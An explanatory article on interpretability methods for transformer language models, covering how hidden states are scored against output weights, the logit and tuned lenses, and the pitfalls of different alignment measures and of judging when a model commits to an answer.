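# How transformer states align with output weights, and when a model commits to an answer

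## How a hidden state becomes a choice of token

A large language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Before writing each token, the model scores every entry in a fixed vocabulary by comparing two vectors, or lists of numbers. The first is the hidden state, which holds what the network has computed so far at the current place in the text. The second is the vocabulary entry's own vector, which stays fixed after training. The vectors for all the entries make up the output weights. The better the hidden state points toward a token's vector, compared with the vectors of rival tokens, the more likely the model is to write that token. This fit is called readout alignment and is unrelated to aligning AI with human values.

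Most language models are transformers, networks that pass the hidden state through a stack of layers, often several dozen, before comparing it with each token's output weights. A researcher can make the same comparison earlier, after layer 10 or layer 20, to see which token would score highest at that point. Often the token that finishes with the highest score scores poorly in the early layers and then climbs steeply. Whether that climb marks the moment when the model commits to an answer depends on how the scores arise, which token the researcher follows, and what "commits" means.

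### From prompt to token

A tokenizer splits the prompt "The capital of France is" into five tokens, one per word, and the model looks up a vector for each in a table of token embeddings. The largest version of GPT-2, the 2019 OpenAI model on which much of this research began, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and 1,600 numbers per vector. *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) gives typical ranges of 30,000 to 130,000 tokens for the vocabulary and 768 to 8,192 numbers per vector.

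The model predicts the next token at the position of "is", whose embedding carries no information about France. The layers have to bring it there. Each layer of a decoder-only transformer (the kind in which a position can draw on earlier positions but not on later ones) has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, so it can carry something about "France" and "capital" over to "is". A feed-forward network then processes each position separately. Neither part overwrites the hidden state. Each computes a vector of the same length and adds it:

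h_l = h_(l−1) + a_l + f_l

Here h_(l−1) is the hidden state that enters layer l, a_l is the attention part's addition, f_l is the feed-forward part's addition, and h_0 is the token embedding. After any layer, the hidden state is the embedding plus everything the layers have added so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this sum the residual stream. They compare it to a communication channel because it does no processing of its own, but every layer reads from it and writes to it. A layer's addition stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it by adding the opposite.

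After the last layer, L, the model turns the hidden state into scores. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, gives the formula in its usual form:

logits = W_U · norm(h_L)

The logits are scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. The final normalization, norm, rescales the hidden state to a standard size and multiplies each of its numbers by a learned factor. The older version, LayerNorm, also subtracts the average, but many newer models use RMSNorm, which does not. W_U is the matrix of output weights, also called the unembedding or output head. It has one output row per token, each as long as the hidden state. The dot stands for a dot product with every row, which multiplies the row and the normalized state number by number and adds up the results. Some models also add a fixed bias to each token's score.

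The dot product that scores a token equals the length of the hidden state times the length of the token's output row times the cosine of the angle between them. A token can therefore score well because the state points in a similar direction to its row, or partly because the row is long. A vocabulary has far more rows than a hidden state has dimensions, so the rows cannot all be perpendicular, and moving the state toward one row generally changes other tokens' scores too.

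In a made-up model with two-number hidden states and three tokens, the output rows are (3, 1) for "Paris", (2, 0) for "Lyon" and (0, 3) for "the". If the normalized final state is (2, 1), the logits are 7, 4 and 3. The softmax function turns these into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total, which gives 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. Only differences between logits affect the probabilities, so adding 100 to every logit would leave them unchanged. "Paris" has a margin of 3 over "Lyon", which makes it e³, or about 20, times as likely.

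The model then outputs either the top-scoring token (greedy decoding) or one drawn at random according to the probabilities. It adds that token to the input and repeats the calculation for the next position.

### One table of vectors or two

Each token has an input embedding and an output row. Models with tied embeddings, such as GPT-2, use the same matrix for both, while untied models learn two separate matrices.

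Tying saves parameters, mostly in small models. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* that the embedding matrices hold over 73% of all parameters in Pythia 70M, a very small research model, but only about 9% at 2.8 billion parameters. To some extent, smaller models use tying and larger ones don't. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 as tied, and the larger DeepSeek-V3-Base and Qwen3-32B as untied. Within the Qwen3 family, models up to 4 billion parameters have tied matrices and those from 8 billion have untied ones.

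In an untied model, the input embedding for "Paris" may have almost nothing in common with the row for "Paris" in the output weights. Lopardo and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.012 between a token's embedding and its output row in an untied version of OLMo-1B, an open research model, which means the two are nearly at right angles on average. There is no reason to expect them to match. Elhage and colleagues consider a model with no layers, which multiplies the embedding directly by the output weights. This model does best by predicting the token that usually comes next, so the embedding of "Barack" should score highly against the output row of "Obama".

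A tied matrix serves as both the input and output matrix, but it is closer to an output matrix. After fitting a linear map between matrices, Lopardo and colleagues found that the tied OLMo-1B matrix had an average cosine of 0.719 with the untied model's output matrix and 0.525 with its input matrix. In both tied and untied models, the output row is the right vector for measuring readout alignment because it produces the logit.

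### The logit lens

The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020, in the blog post *interpreting GPT*. It is the output calculation applied to the hidden state of an earlier layer:

logits at layer l = W_U · norm(h_l)

The lens uses the model's own normalization and output weights, so it needs no training. In the made-up model above, suppose the normalized state some layers earlier was (0, 2). The logits are then 2 for "Paris", 0 for "Lyon" and 6 for "the". The lens's top token is "the", but "Paris" already has a higher logit than "Lyon".

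The residual stream makes this possible because hidden states have the same length after every layer, so the output weights fit any of them. Each layer only adds to the stream, so the final state equals h_l plus all the later additions. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) describes the logit lens as setting those later additions to zero. The logit lens is therefore a poor forecast of what the remaining layers will do, but *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) deliberately uses the plain logit lens for a different purpose, to measure how close the stream already is to a state from which the answer can be read directly.

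Matching lengths do not guarantee a meaningful result. Nostalgebraist pointed out that a network could perform the same computation as GPT-2 but rotate its vectors at every layer, and multiplying a middle state by the output weights would then give nonsense. Nostalgebraist offered two reasons why GPT-2 does not do this. Adding to a running sum makes it easy to leave the existing coordinates alone, and weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favors many small changes over a few big ones. These reasons suggest, but do not prove, that layers share roughly the same coordinates, and the readout is unreliable in the early layers of many models.

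The first results came from running the largest GPT-2 on the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. Readings from the earliest layers were sometimes nonsense and sometimes only superficially plausible, such as a word of the right part of speech. Later readings converged on the final output, often well before the last of the 48 layers. After "aut", for example, an early reading was "oreceptor", and later layers settled on "oregressive", which completes "autoregressive".

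GPT-2's early layers almost never resembled the input, although Nostalgebraist had expected them to because the model uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to compute output scores. After a single layer, the readout was already closer to the final output than to the input token. Nostalgebraist qualified this in an addendum, noting that in many cases the input token still ranked in the hundreds or thousands out of about 50,000.

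Later work followed prompts much like the one about France. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, asked GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, for the capital of Poland. The top token under the lens was "Poland" at layer 18. It was still "Poland" after layer 19 added its attention output, and changed to "Warsaw" after that layer added its feed-forward output. *MicroLens* (2026) traced how a 34-layer model handles questions that lead from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. At the last token, the state (Texas, for Dallas) became readable before the capital (Austin), though the logit lens picked up the state only from layer 25. But in 77% of prompts that lead from a world city to its country and then to the country's capital, a refined version of the lens showed the capital at the same layer as the country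 or earlier.

"Poland" ranked first in the vocabulary at layer 18 but was not the answer, which shows the risk of reading too much into a single layer. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide to these methods for non-experts, notes more generally that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked token.

### Which token to follow

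To plot a rise, a researcher has to pick a token to follow, called the target. Common choices are the correct answer, the next token of the source text (the reference token), and the token the model emits, and these can differ. Suppose a travel guide contains the sentence "The capital of Australia is often overlooked by tourists", and a weak model receives the first five words. The correct answer is "Canberra", the reference token is "often", and the model emits "Sydney". A curve for "Sydney" tracks the model's eventual output. A curve for "Canberra" tracks whether the right answer is readable along the way, and it could rise and fall again without "Canberra" ever becoming the top-ranked token.

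Labels in the literature can blur the difference between the correct token and the token the model finally chooses. In nostalgebraist's plots, "correct output" means the reference token, while the plots of ranks follow the model's own final top choice. The two differ after "model with 175", where the text continues with "billion" but GPT-2's top choice was "million" in intermediate layers and a comma at the end. *The Hard Decision Layer* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) separates the two in its study of multiple-choice questions. It locates the decision layer by the rank of the option the model finally picks, and uses the correct option to compute accuracy separately.

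This is simplest when the answer is a single token, because each row of the output weights corresponds to one token. Billa therefore tests only single-token answers. With a longer answer, the lens at the first position can show only the answer's first token.

### Supplied text and self-written text

The text before the current position is a teacher-forced context if the researcher supplies it, regardless of what the model would have written, and a self-generated context if the model produced it one token at a time.

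A run is teacher-forced when the model is fed the text instead of generating it during that run, even if the model wrote the text earlier. For example, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) has a model write a response under a neutral prompt, then feeds that response back to it under two other prompts. The second step is teacher-forced. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) argues that hidden states may behave differently during generation and teacher forcing.

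### Depth and time

A transformer's hidden states can be arranged in a grid, with a column for each token position and a row for each layer. Applying the logit lens at one position decodes the states in one column. These states all come from one forward pass, the run through the layers that produces the scores for one next token. Commitment depth is the layer in a column after which the readable preference no longer departs from the final output, under a stated rule. Commitment time is measured across columns, as the token position after which the preferred answer no longer changes before the model writes it, also under a stated rule.

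Two studies of the same small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, measured commitment differently, one across layers and the other across token positions. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal gave it multiple-choice questions and found that the option it finally picked rose most sharply in rank at layer 25. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, asked it to write a five-line response ending in a verdict on whether the sum of four numbers was even. At each position before the verdict, they compared the model's probabilities of continuing with "yes" and with "no". On average, the preference settled about 17 tokens before the verdict became visible.

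Neither number can be converted into the other. A model might settle by layer 25 in every forward pass and still favor "yes" at one position and "no" at the next. It might also favor "yes" for fifty positions in a row, even though the lens shows that preference only in the last few layers at each position.

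## How to measure alignment between a hidden state and output weights

The two studies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct also used different measures, one based on ranks and the other on probabilities. Other researchers use logits, margins or cosines. These measures can give different results for the same hidden state. A curve that is steep under one measure can be straight under another, and the token with the highest cosine may not have the highest logit.

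### Scores, ranks and angles

In the formulas below, x is the hidden state after the final normalization, w_t is the target's output row, w_r is the output row of a named rival, and w̄ is the average of all output rows. Double bars mean the length of a vector.

| Measure | Formula | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Target logit | w_t · x | All rivals |
| Probability | softmax of the logits | Which rival is closest; most changes near 0% and 100% |
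| Rank | 1 + the number of tokens with a higher logit | The size of any lead or deficit |
| Margin | w_t · x − w_r · x | Every token except the two named |
| Cosine | w_t · x / (‖w_t‖ ‖x‖) | Row length, state length, all rivals |
| Centered cosine | the same, with w_t − w̄ in place of w_t | Centered row length, state length, individual rivals |
| Projection on the row difference | (w_t − w_r) · x / ‖w_t − w_r‖ | Every other token; how far apart the two rows are |

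Only differences between logits affect the probabilities, so a target logit may rise from layer to layer just because all the logits are rising. Subtracting the average logit from each logit corrects for this. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) shows that subtracting the average row w̄ from every row of the output weights has the same effect, making the average logit zero without changing the probabilities.

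A margin between two tokens' logits cancels anything that raises both equally. If a prompt calls for one of two names, the margin cancels whatever favors names in general. But it covers only two tokens. Guda, in a 2026 post on the geometry of the residual stream, points out that a token ranks first only if its logit is higher than every other token's, so one large projection proves little. A margin can also grow because the other token's logit falls. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that damage to a model can therefore look like an improvement. If the model starts out favoring the wrong answer, anything that flattens its predictions lowers that answer's logit and raises the margin. They advise checking the two logits separately.

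The projection in the last line of the table is the margin divided by the length of the row difference. It has the same sign as the margin, and its absolute value is the distance from the state to the boundary where the two tokens have equal logits.

Probability accounts for all the competing tokens at once, but it does not change in proportion to the target's margin. Suppose only two tokens matter and the target's margin rises by 2 at each layer, from −4 to 4. Its probability goes from 1.8% to 11.9%, 50%, 88.1% and 98.2%. The probability rises fastest in the middle even though the margin grows by the same amount each time, so a steep rise in probability does not show that one layer did more than its neighbors.

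Heimersheim and Nanda show the same effect in GPT-2 Medium, using the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". They used activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another and records how the output changes. Around layer 17, a modest increase in the margin produced a jump in probability. The log probability leveled off after that layer. The rank jumped around layer 15, where the target's logit passed those of the last tokens ahead of it, but did not reflect the other changes. A token can gain five logits without passing another token, or gain half a logit and pass thousands whose logits are close together.

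Probabilities near zero can also hide a drop in an option's score. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of how models answer multiple-choice questions, notes that logits show when a component pushes an option below the average score. After softmax, a below-average option and an average one may both have probabilities near zero. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) makes a similar argument. In its experiments on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, the last token of the subject also seemed to matter more when measured by probability than by the margin. When measures disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust the margin most.

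All these measures depend on the final normalization. Without it, a logit can rise just because the residual stream vector has grown longer. Rescaling a state doesn't change its cosines, but the normalization's learned factors change its direction. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) instead multiplies the target's centered output row by these factors, divides by the length of the final state, and uses the result to score what each component adds to the stream. Moving the factors from the state to the row doesn't change the logit, but it generally changes the cosine.

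### Why the best cosine can lose

A normalized state h = (3, 1) has a cosine of 0.949 with output row A = (1, 0) and 0.894 with output row B = (2, 2), so it points more nearly toward A. But the logits are 3 for A and 8 for B, because B's greater length (2.83 versus 1) outweighs its slightly lower cosine. If these are the only two tokens, the model gives B a probability of 99.3%.

Suppose that a few layers earlier the state was (1, 3). Its cosine with A was 0.316, so A's cosine triples between the two layers, while B's is 0.894 at both. B's logit is 8 at both layers and A's rises only from 1 to 3, so B stays ahead, but someone looking only at the cosines could easily conclude that the model had switched from B to A. Even a cosine of 1 does not guarantee the highest logit, because the state (1, 0) points exactly along A and still gives B the higher logit, 2 to 1. To find the winner, a researcher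 has to multiply each token's cosine by the length of its row and compare the results across tokens, which gives the same ranking as the logits.

Centering the rows helps in this case. The average of A and B is (1.5, 1), so the centered rows are (−0.5, −1) and (0.5, 1). The state's cosine is −0.707 with A's centered row and 0.707 with B's, which correctly ranks B first. This always works with two tokens, because their centered rows are equally long and point in opposite directions, but it can fail with more. For example, if a third token has the row (−3, −2), the average row is (0, 0) and centering leaves every row unchanged. A then has the highest cosine again, even though B still has the highest logit.

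Centering real output rows removes a shift away from the origin that they share. Stollenwerk and colleagues explain that a hidden state aligned with this shift has a similar nonzero cosine with nearly every row. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (2025) traces the shift to Adam, the usual algorithm for training language models. Under plain gradient descent, the average row would stay at its initial value.

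Cosines also depend on the choice of coordinates, which a model's behavior does not determine. In the example with A and B, doubling the second number of the hidden state and halving the second number of each row changes the state to (3, 2) and B to (2, 1), while A stays (1, 0). The logits are still 3 and 8, but the order of the cosines flips, with 0.832 for A and 0.992 for B. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove more generally that if two models with linear output heads give identical logits on every input, an invertible linear map turns one model's final states into the other's, with a matching change to the rows. The proof assumes that the states and the rows each span the whole space.

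*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) draws the same distinction for linear readouts in general. A score stays the same when the coordinates change, but measuring an angle requires an inner product (a rule for lengths and angles), which the researcher has to supply. The ordinary cosine uses the dot product. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) describes an alternative from earlier work by Park and colleagues, the causal inner product, which makes the directions of two concepts perpendicular if the concepts can vary independently. A cosine in a model's own coordinates can still describe that model, but comparing cosines between models is riskier.

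Row length affects which token scores highest in real models too. Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, studied counting questions in Qwen3-8B. The output rows for the digits 1 to 9 have an average length of 1.455, compared with 1.638 for the whole vocabulary and 1.845 for the space token. Garcia multiplied the lengths of the digit rows by two or three without changing their directions. The correct digit then scored highest in the whole vocabulary on about 26.5% of questions, up from 0%. It scored highest among the nine digits on 26.8% of questions both before and after the change. The cosines between the hidden states and the digit rows also stayed the same, so a cosine plot would not have shown the effect.

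None of the measures in the table corrects for how common a token is. The final normalization in GPT-2 includes a bias, a fixed vector that it adds to every state. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) found that the dot product of this vector with a word's output row tracks how often the word occurs, so the bias raises the logits of common words relative to rare ones in every context. *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings* (2024) found a direction shared by the output rows that encodes the logarithm of each token's average probability. Row length is also related to frequency. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports that in GPT-2 small, tokens the model is less likely to produce tend to have longer rows. Taking a cosine removes the effect of row length, but the effect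 of direction remains. A margin between two equally common tokens cancels most of the frequency effect. For other targets, a researcher can subtract the token's average logit over unrelated prompts.

### Separability and alignment

The measures above score one hidden state at a time. In *Unifying Attention Heads and Task Vectors via Hidden State Geometry*, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) consider a whole set of states with known labels, such as a model's states for positive and negative film reviews. They study in-context learning, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples before the query. They distinguish two reasons why a model may mislabel the reviews. The states for the two labels may be mixed together, or they may be well separated, but along a direction that is not aligned with the output weights.

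For two labels, A and B, they define the separability of n hidden states along a direction u of length 1:

S(u) = (number of A-states with u · h ≥ 0 + number of B-states with u · h < 0) / n

S(u) is the share of states on the correct side of a flat boundary perpendicular to u. The maximum separability, S*, is the highest value of S(u) over all directions.

The paper's main theorem is that accuracy cannot exceed S*. The model chooses between A and B by comparing w_A · h with w_B · h, so its choice depends on the sign of (w_A − w_B) · h. The decision boundary is therefore perpendicular to the row difference w_A − w_B, and by definition no direction does better than S*. Other tokens in the vocabulary can only lower accuracy, by outscoring the correct label.

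Accuracy equals S* if two conditions hold. The first, which Yang and colleagues call output alignment, is that for every state, one of the two labels outscores all other tokens. The second, which they call directional alignment, is that the row difference w_A − w_B points along a direction that achieves S*. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since many neighboring directions usually sort a finite set of states equally well.

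Accuracy can fall far below the limit. Suppose the output rows are A = (1, 0) and B = (2, 2), and the correct label is A for the state (3, 1) and B for the state (1, 3). The direction (1, −1), scaled to length 1, separates the two states perfectly, so S* is 100%. But B has the higher logit for both states, so accuracy is 50%. The row difference A − B = (−1, −2) has a cosine of only 0.316 with the separating direction.

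With more than two labels, Yang and colleagues apply the same reasoning to each pair of labels. The limit on accuracy is then the average of the pairs' S* values, weighted by the number of states in each pair.

The boundary in S(u) always passes through the origin, because the formula compares u · h with zero, so it can't separate some labels that another line could. Suppose the A-states are (5, 0) and (0, 5) and the B-state is (3, 4). All three have length 5, but (3, 4) is a positive mixture of the other two, so any boundary through the origin that puts both A-states on the correct side also puts the B-state on that side. S* is therefore two thirds, although the line where the coordinates add up to 6, which misses the origin, separates the labels perfectly.

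Searching every direction for S* is impractical, so Yang and colleagues train a linear probe, a small classifier that predicts the label from the hidden state. They train it on half of the states and report its accuracy on the other half as the separability score. Testing on unseen states is essential because Llama2-70B, their main model, has 8,192 numbers per hidden state, and they evaluate at most 1,000 queries per dataset. When there are fewer states than dimensions, some direction will generally sort the states perfectly, even if the labels are random. Unlike S*, the probe also includes an offset by default in the software they used, so its boundary need not pass through the origin, and it can separate states that no choice of output rows would.

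Output alignment at a given layer can be measured as the share of states for which the correct label has the highest logit in the whole vocabulary, which is the accuracy of the logit lens at that layer. Billa uses the same quantity and writes the final normalization into the formula. The measure counts only correct labels, so a model that settles firmly on wrong answers scores zero.

Four further measures estimate directional alignment. All of them use v, the row difference w_A − w_B scaled to length 1.

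- Singular alignment subtracts the average state from every state and finds the two directions along which the states then vary most, called the top singular vectors. It is the larger of their two absolute cosines with v.
- Variance-based alignment is the share of the states' total variance that lies along v. (The formula in the paper's appendix omits the division by the total.)
- Mean-based alignment is the distance along v from the average B-state to the average A-state, divided by the typical spread within the two groups along v. If the averages are 2 apart and the spread is 0.5, it equals 4.
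- Composite alignment is the product of the variance-based and mean-based measures. If v carries 3% of the variance in that example, it equals 0.12.

Singular alignment works as an estimate only if the states vary most along the direction that separates the labels, but they may vary more with topic or style. Guda found that the output row of the predicted token is nearly perpendicular (about 84 to 87 degrees) to the main axes of variation across prompts. Singular and variance-based alignment also have no sign, so both could be high for a model that swapped the two labels every time and had zero accuracy. The mean-based measure would be negative in that case.

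None of the four measures depends on which side of the boundary the states are on. Suppose the margin of A over B averages −1 for the A-states and −5 for the B-states, with little spread. The two groups are far apart along v, so the mean-based measure is high, but B scores higher than A for almost every state. Output alignment would detect this. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, output and directional alignment mostly rose together, in later layers than separability did.

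### What counts as a high value

A cosine of 0.1 can be far above chance in a space with thousands of dimensions. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√d. For d = 4,096, the size of a hidden state in Qwen3-8B, the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016. The average absolute cosine is about 0.012, and Garcia measured 0.013 for random directions. In Garcia's tests, a direction that predicts the token the model is about to write had a cosine of 0.115 with the output weights, about seven standard deviations above zero. In GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, the standard deviation is 0.036, so a cosine of 0.1 would be less than three standard deviations above zero.

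Searching for the best match raises the cosine expected by chance. Among N independent random directions, the highest cosine with a given state is roughly √(2 ln N / d), which is a slight overestimate. For the 151,936 output rows of Qwen3-8B, the formula gives 0.076, almost five times the standard deviation. This correction is necessary when a researcher searches the vocabulary for the row nearest to a state, but not when the target is chosen in advance. Picking the best of 36 layers or of several probes also inflates the result, though by less.

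Output rows share a common shift, and the rows of related tokens also cluster together. Garcia found an average cosine of 0.735 between the rows of different digits in Qwen3-8B, so a state that moves toward "3" tends to raise the logits of "4" and "5" as well. A baseline from the model itself is therefore safer than the formula, which treats rows as independent random directions. One option is to compare the state with the rows of other tokens that are similar in kind and frequency. For probes, the usual check is to shuffle the labels and train again. Garcia's probes explained 99% of the variation in the true counts and none in the shuffled ones.

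Accuracy measures also have chance levels. Guessing gives 50% accuracy for a probe that chooses between two equally common labels, but close to 0% for output alignment, which chooses from the whole vocabulary. This difference alone can explain part of the gap between a separability curve and an output-alignment curve. Restricting the readout to the label tokens makes the comparison fairer. In another of Garcia's counting tests, Qwen3-8B was right 0% of the time when choosing from the full vocabulary and 13.7% of the time when choosing from the nine digits, where guessing would give 11.1%.

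### Answers longer than one token

Yang and colleagues assume that each label is a single token, and they caution that their framework may not extend to longer outputs. Many answers are longer. Suppose a model is about to name a city. It gives "New" a probability of 50%, "Boston" 35% and "NYC" 10%, and once "New" is in place it gives "York" 60%. For simplicity, let "Boston" and "NYC" each be one token. Which city is ahead depends on the scoring rule:

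| Scoring rule | New York | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the first token | 50% | 35% |
| Probability of the whole answer | 30% | 35% |
| Average log-probability per token | −0.60 | −1.05 |
| Total probability over listed phrasings | 40% | 35% |

The first token of an answer is the easiest to track, because it needs only one position and one output row. But if the answer is "New York", the probability of the first token also includes every other answer that begins with "New", such as "New Orleans".

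Using the probability of the whole answer avoids this. Researchers usually compute it as a sum of log-probabilities, one for each token given the tokens before it. Each added token can only lower the sum, so short answers are favored. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens favors long answers with predictable endings, such as "New York", where "York" is easy to predict after "New".

Both versions have another problem at earlier layers. To score "York", the researcher has to supply "New", so the hidden state that predicts "York" already depends on part of the answer. Being able to read "York" from that state at an earlier layer does not show that the model was going to write "New York" rather than "New Orleans" before it wrote "New".

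Different wordings of one answer, such as "computer" and "PC", split its probability, so a less likely answer with a single wording can come out ahead (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021). Adding up the probabilities of several phrasings addresses this problem, but the total depends on the list, and an answer with ten listed phrasings has an advantage over an answer with two. *Surface Form Competition*, the paper that describes the problem, instead compares an answer's probability after the question with its probability after a generic prompt for the same kind of task. This improved multiple-choice accuracy for all the GPT-2 and GPT-3 models tested. But the corrected score is higher for answers that the question makes more likely than usual, including some that the model would rarely write, so it is a poor guide to the model's next output.

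In *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) tried to reduce the competition by changing the prompt. Listing the answer choices and including even one solved example moved probability onto the listed wordings. For some models, however, neither this prompt nor the corrected scores improved accuracy, and either could lower it.

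For a study of layers, it is simpler to choose answers whose first tokens differ. Another option is to have the model reply with a letter, as in a multiple-choice test, so that the target is a single token. The curve for that token shows the layer where the letter becomes readable, but the model may have worked out the answer several layers earlier.

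## Translating intermediate layers before reading them

Training fits the output weights to the last layer's hidden states, so a middle layer may store the answer "Paris" along a different direction from that token's row in the output weights, as in nostalgebraist's example of a network that rotates its vectors at every layer. The logit lens then gives "Paris" a low score even though the middle layer already encodes it.

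In the made-up model with output rows (3, 1) for "Paris", (2, 0) for "Lyon" and (0, 3) for "the", the final state (2, 1) gave logits of 7, 4 and 3. Suppose a middle layer holds the same state turned by 90 degrees, as (−1, 2). The logits are then −1, −2 and 6, so "the" ranks first. A later layer that adds (3, −1) turns the state back to (2, 1) and raises the logit of "Paris" by 8. That layer only changes the coordinates, but on a plot of logits by layer it would look like the point where the model reaches its answer.

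The answer may therefore be present in a middle layer even when alignment there is low, and a late rise in alignment may partly come from a change of coordinates. One remedy is to translate the middle state into the last layer's coordinates before applying the output weights. In the example, a matrix does this by rotating every state back by 90 degrees.

*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni, 2026) shows how much translation can matter. It tested eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, measuring how often an intermediate layer's top-ranked token matched the model's final one. With a trained translation, the two matched at 28% to 33% of positions after layer 1 and at about 56% in the middle layers. With the plain logit lens, they matched at about 1% of positions in the early layers and 3% to 10% in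 the middle ones, reaching 30% to 50% only in roughly the last fifth of the layers.

Under the logit lens alone, these models appear to do almost all their computation in the final layers. The translated readings suggest that a change of coordinates explains much of the late rise in the logit lens readings, but not all of it, because the translated readings also improve with depth. Lombardo and colleagues did not alter any hidden states, so their results do not show that the models use the information the translation finds.

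### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues introduced the best-known trained translation, the tuned lens, in 2023. It has one affine map per layer, which multiplies the hidden state by a matrix A_l and adds a constant vector b_l:

logits at layer l = W_U · norm(A_l h_l + b_l)

The logit lens skips the later layers, which may add much the same vector whatever the input, and the output weights may depend on that vector. The constant b_l makes up for its absence. The matrix A_l corrects for changes in direction and scale. Belrose and colleagues found that the covariance of hidden states differs more between layers that are farther apart, and often changes sharply at the last layer. A few dimensions also have extremely high variance in some layers but not in others.

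To train the map for layer l, they ran the model on ordinary text without changing its weights. At each position they compared two distributions over the vocabulary: the model's final one, p, and the one that the lens computed from h_l, q_l. They then adjusted A_l and b_l to reduce the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two:

KL(p ‖ q_l) = sum over tokens v of p(v) · log(p(v) / q_l(v))

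This is zero when the distributions match and grows as q_l gives too little probability to tokens that p favors. Training fits the lens to the model's own output rather than the correct answer, so if the model answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia, the lens learns to predict "Sydney".

Before training, each map is identical to the logit lens because A_l leaves the state unchanged. Training took 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, or about 66 million tokens. For the largest GPT-2, each A_l has about 2.6 million parameters, whereas separate output weights would have 80 million per layer.

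The tuned lens worked on models where the logit lens had failed. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 on a sample text, but the tuned lens did. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the logit lens's top token was often just the input token in more than half the layers. The tuned lens also had lower perplexity, meaning it gave the text's actual next tokens higher probabilities.

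Belrose and colleagues also checked whether each lens favored certain tokens overall. They averaged each token's probability over a large body of text and compared the averages with those from the final layer. The tuned lens was far less biased than the logit lens, which was off by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence for most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits.

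Later comparisons are more mixed. Billa found that the tuned lens raised accuracy on geography questions from 26.0% to 69.8% at layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B. But Billa also used both lenses to choose a layer for steering, or adding a vector to the hidden state to push the model toward a given answer. The logit lens identified the best layer or one nearly as good in four of five task families, while the tuned lens did so only for geography. For analogies, the tuned lens identified layer 21, where steering had 8% of the effect it had at layer 24. Billa attributes this to steering acting on the untranslated state, which is what the logit lens measures.

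The tuned lens also helped little with image inputs. *LatentLens* (2026) tested it on four pairings of a language model with an image encoder. The lens raised the share of interpretable readings by 1.8 percentage points in one pairing and lowered it in the other three.

### Readings that run ahead of the model

A trained map might supply a prediction that the model has not yet made. Belrose and colleagues argue that training on the model's own output does not reward the lens for learning more than the model has learned. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the lens cannot learn anything beyond what the model has already computed.

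This prevents the lens from learning facts the model lacks, but the lens can still learn computations that later layers perform. The training target comes from the last layer, so the map for layer 10 gets a lower loss if it predicts the results of layers 11 onward. Suppose the state after layer 10 encodes that the text asks for a capital and that the country is France, and a later layer retrieves "Paris". In the training text, such states nearly always lead to "Paris", so the map can learn to turn the direction for France into the output row for "Paris". The lens then shows "Paris" at layer 10, before the model has retrieved it.

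*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper numbers layers from 0 to 100, as percentages of the model's depth. For one prompt, the model had to identify Mars before it could answer "red". The tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onward. The logit lens gave unreadable output below layer 58, but above that it showed "Mars" and then "red".

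They also found that in the first third of the model, nearly all the difference between the tuned lens and the logit lens came from the constant b_l, which is the same for every input. This constant can't fully explain the early results of Lombardo and colleagues, since a lens that always favored the same tokens would not match the model's choice at 28% of positions. But many of those matches could come from common word pairs, such as "United" followed by "States", which a map can learn to predict from the current token alone.

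There is also evidence that a tuned lens can reveal predictions that later layers change. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* used sequences from an artificial random process whose true next-token probabilities are known. The tuned lens's readings in early-to-middle layers were closer to these probabilities than the model's final output was. The lens's training target did not contain the true probabilities, so the paper attributes the better predictions to the model and suggests that later layers move away from them. But when an early reading matches the final answer, the lens alone can't show whether the model had already computed that answer by that layer or the lens's learned map completed the computation.

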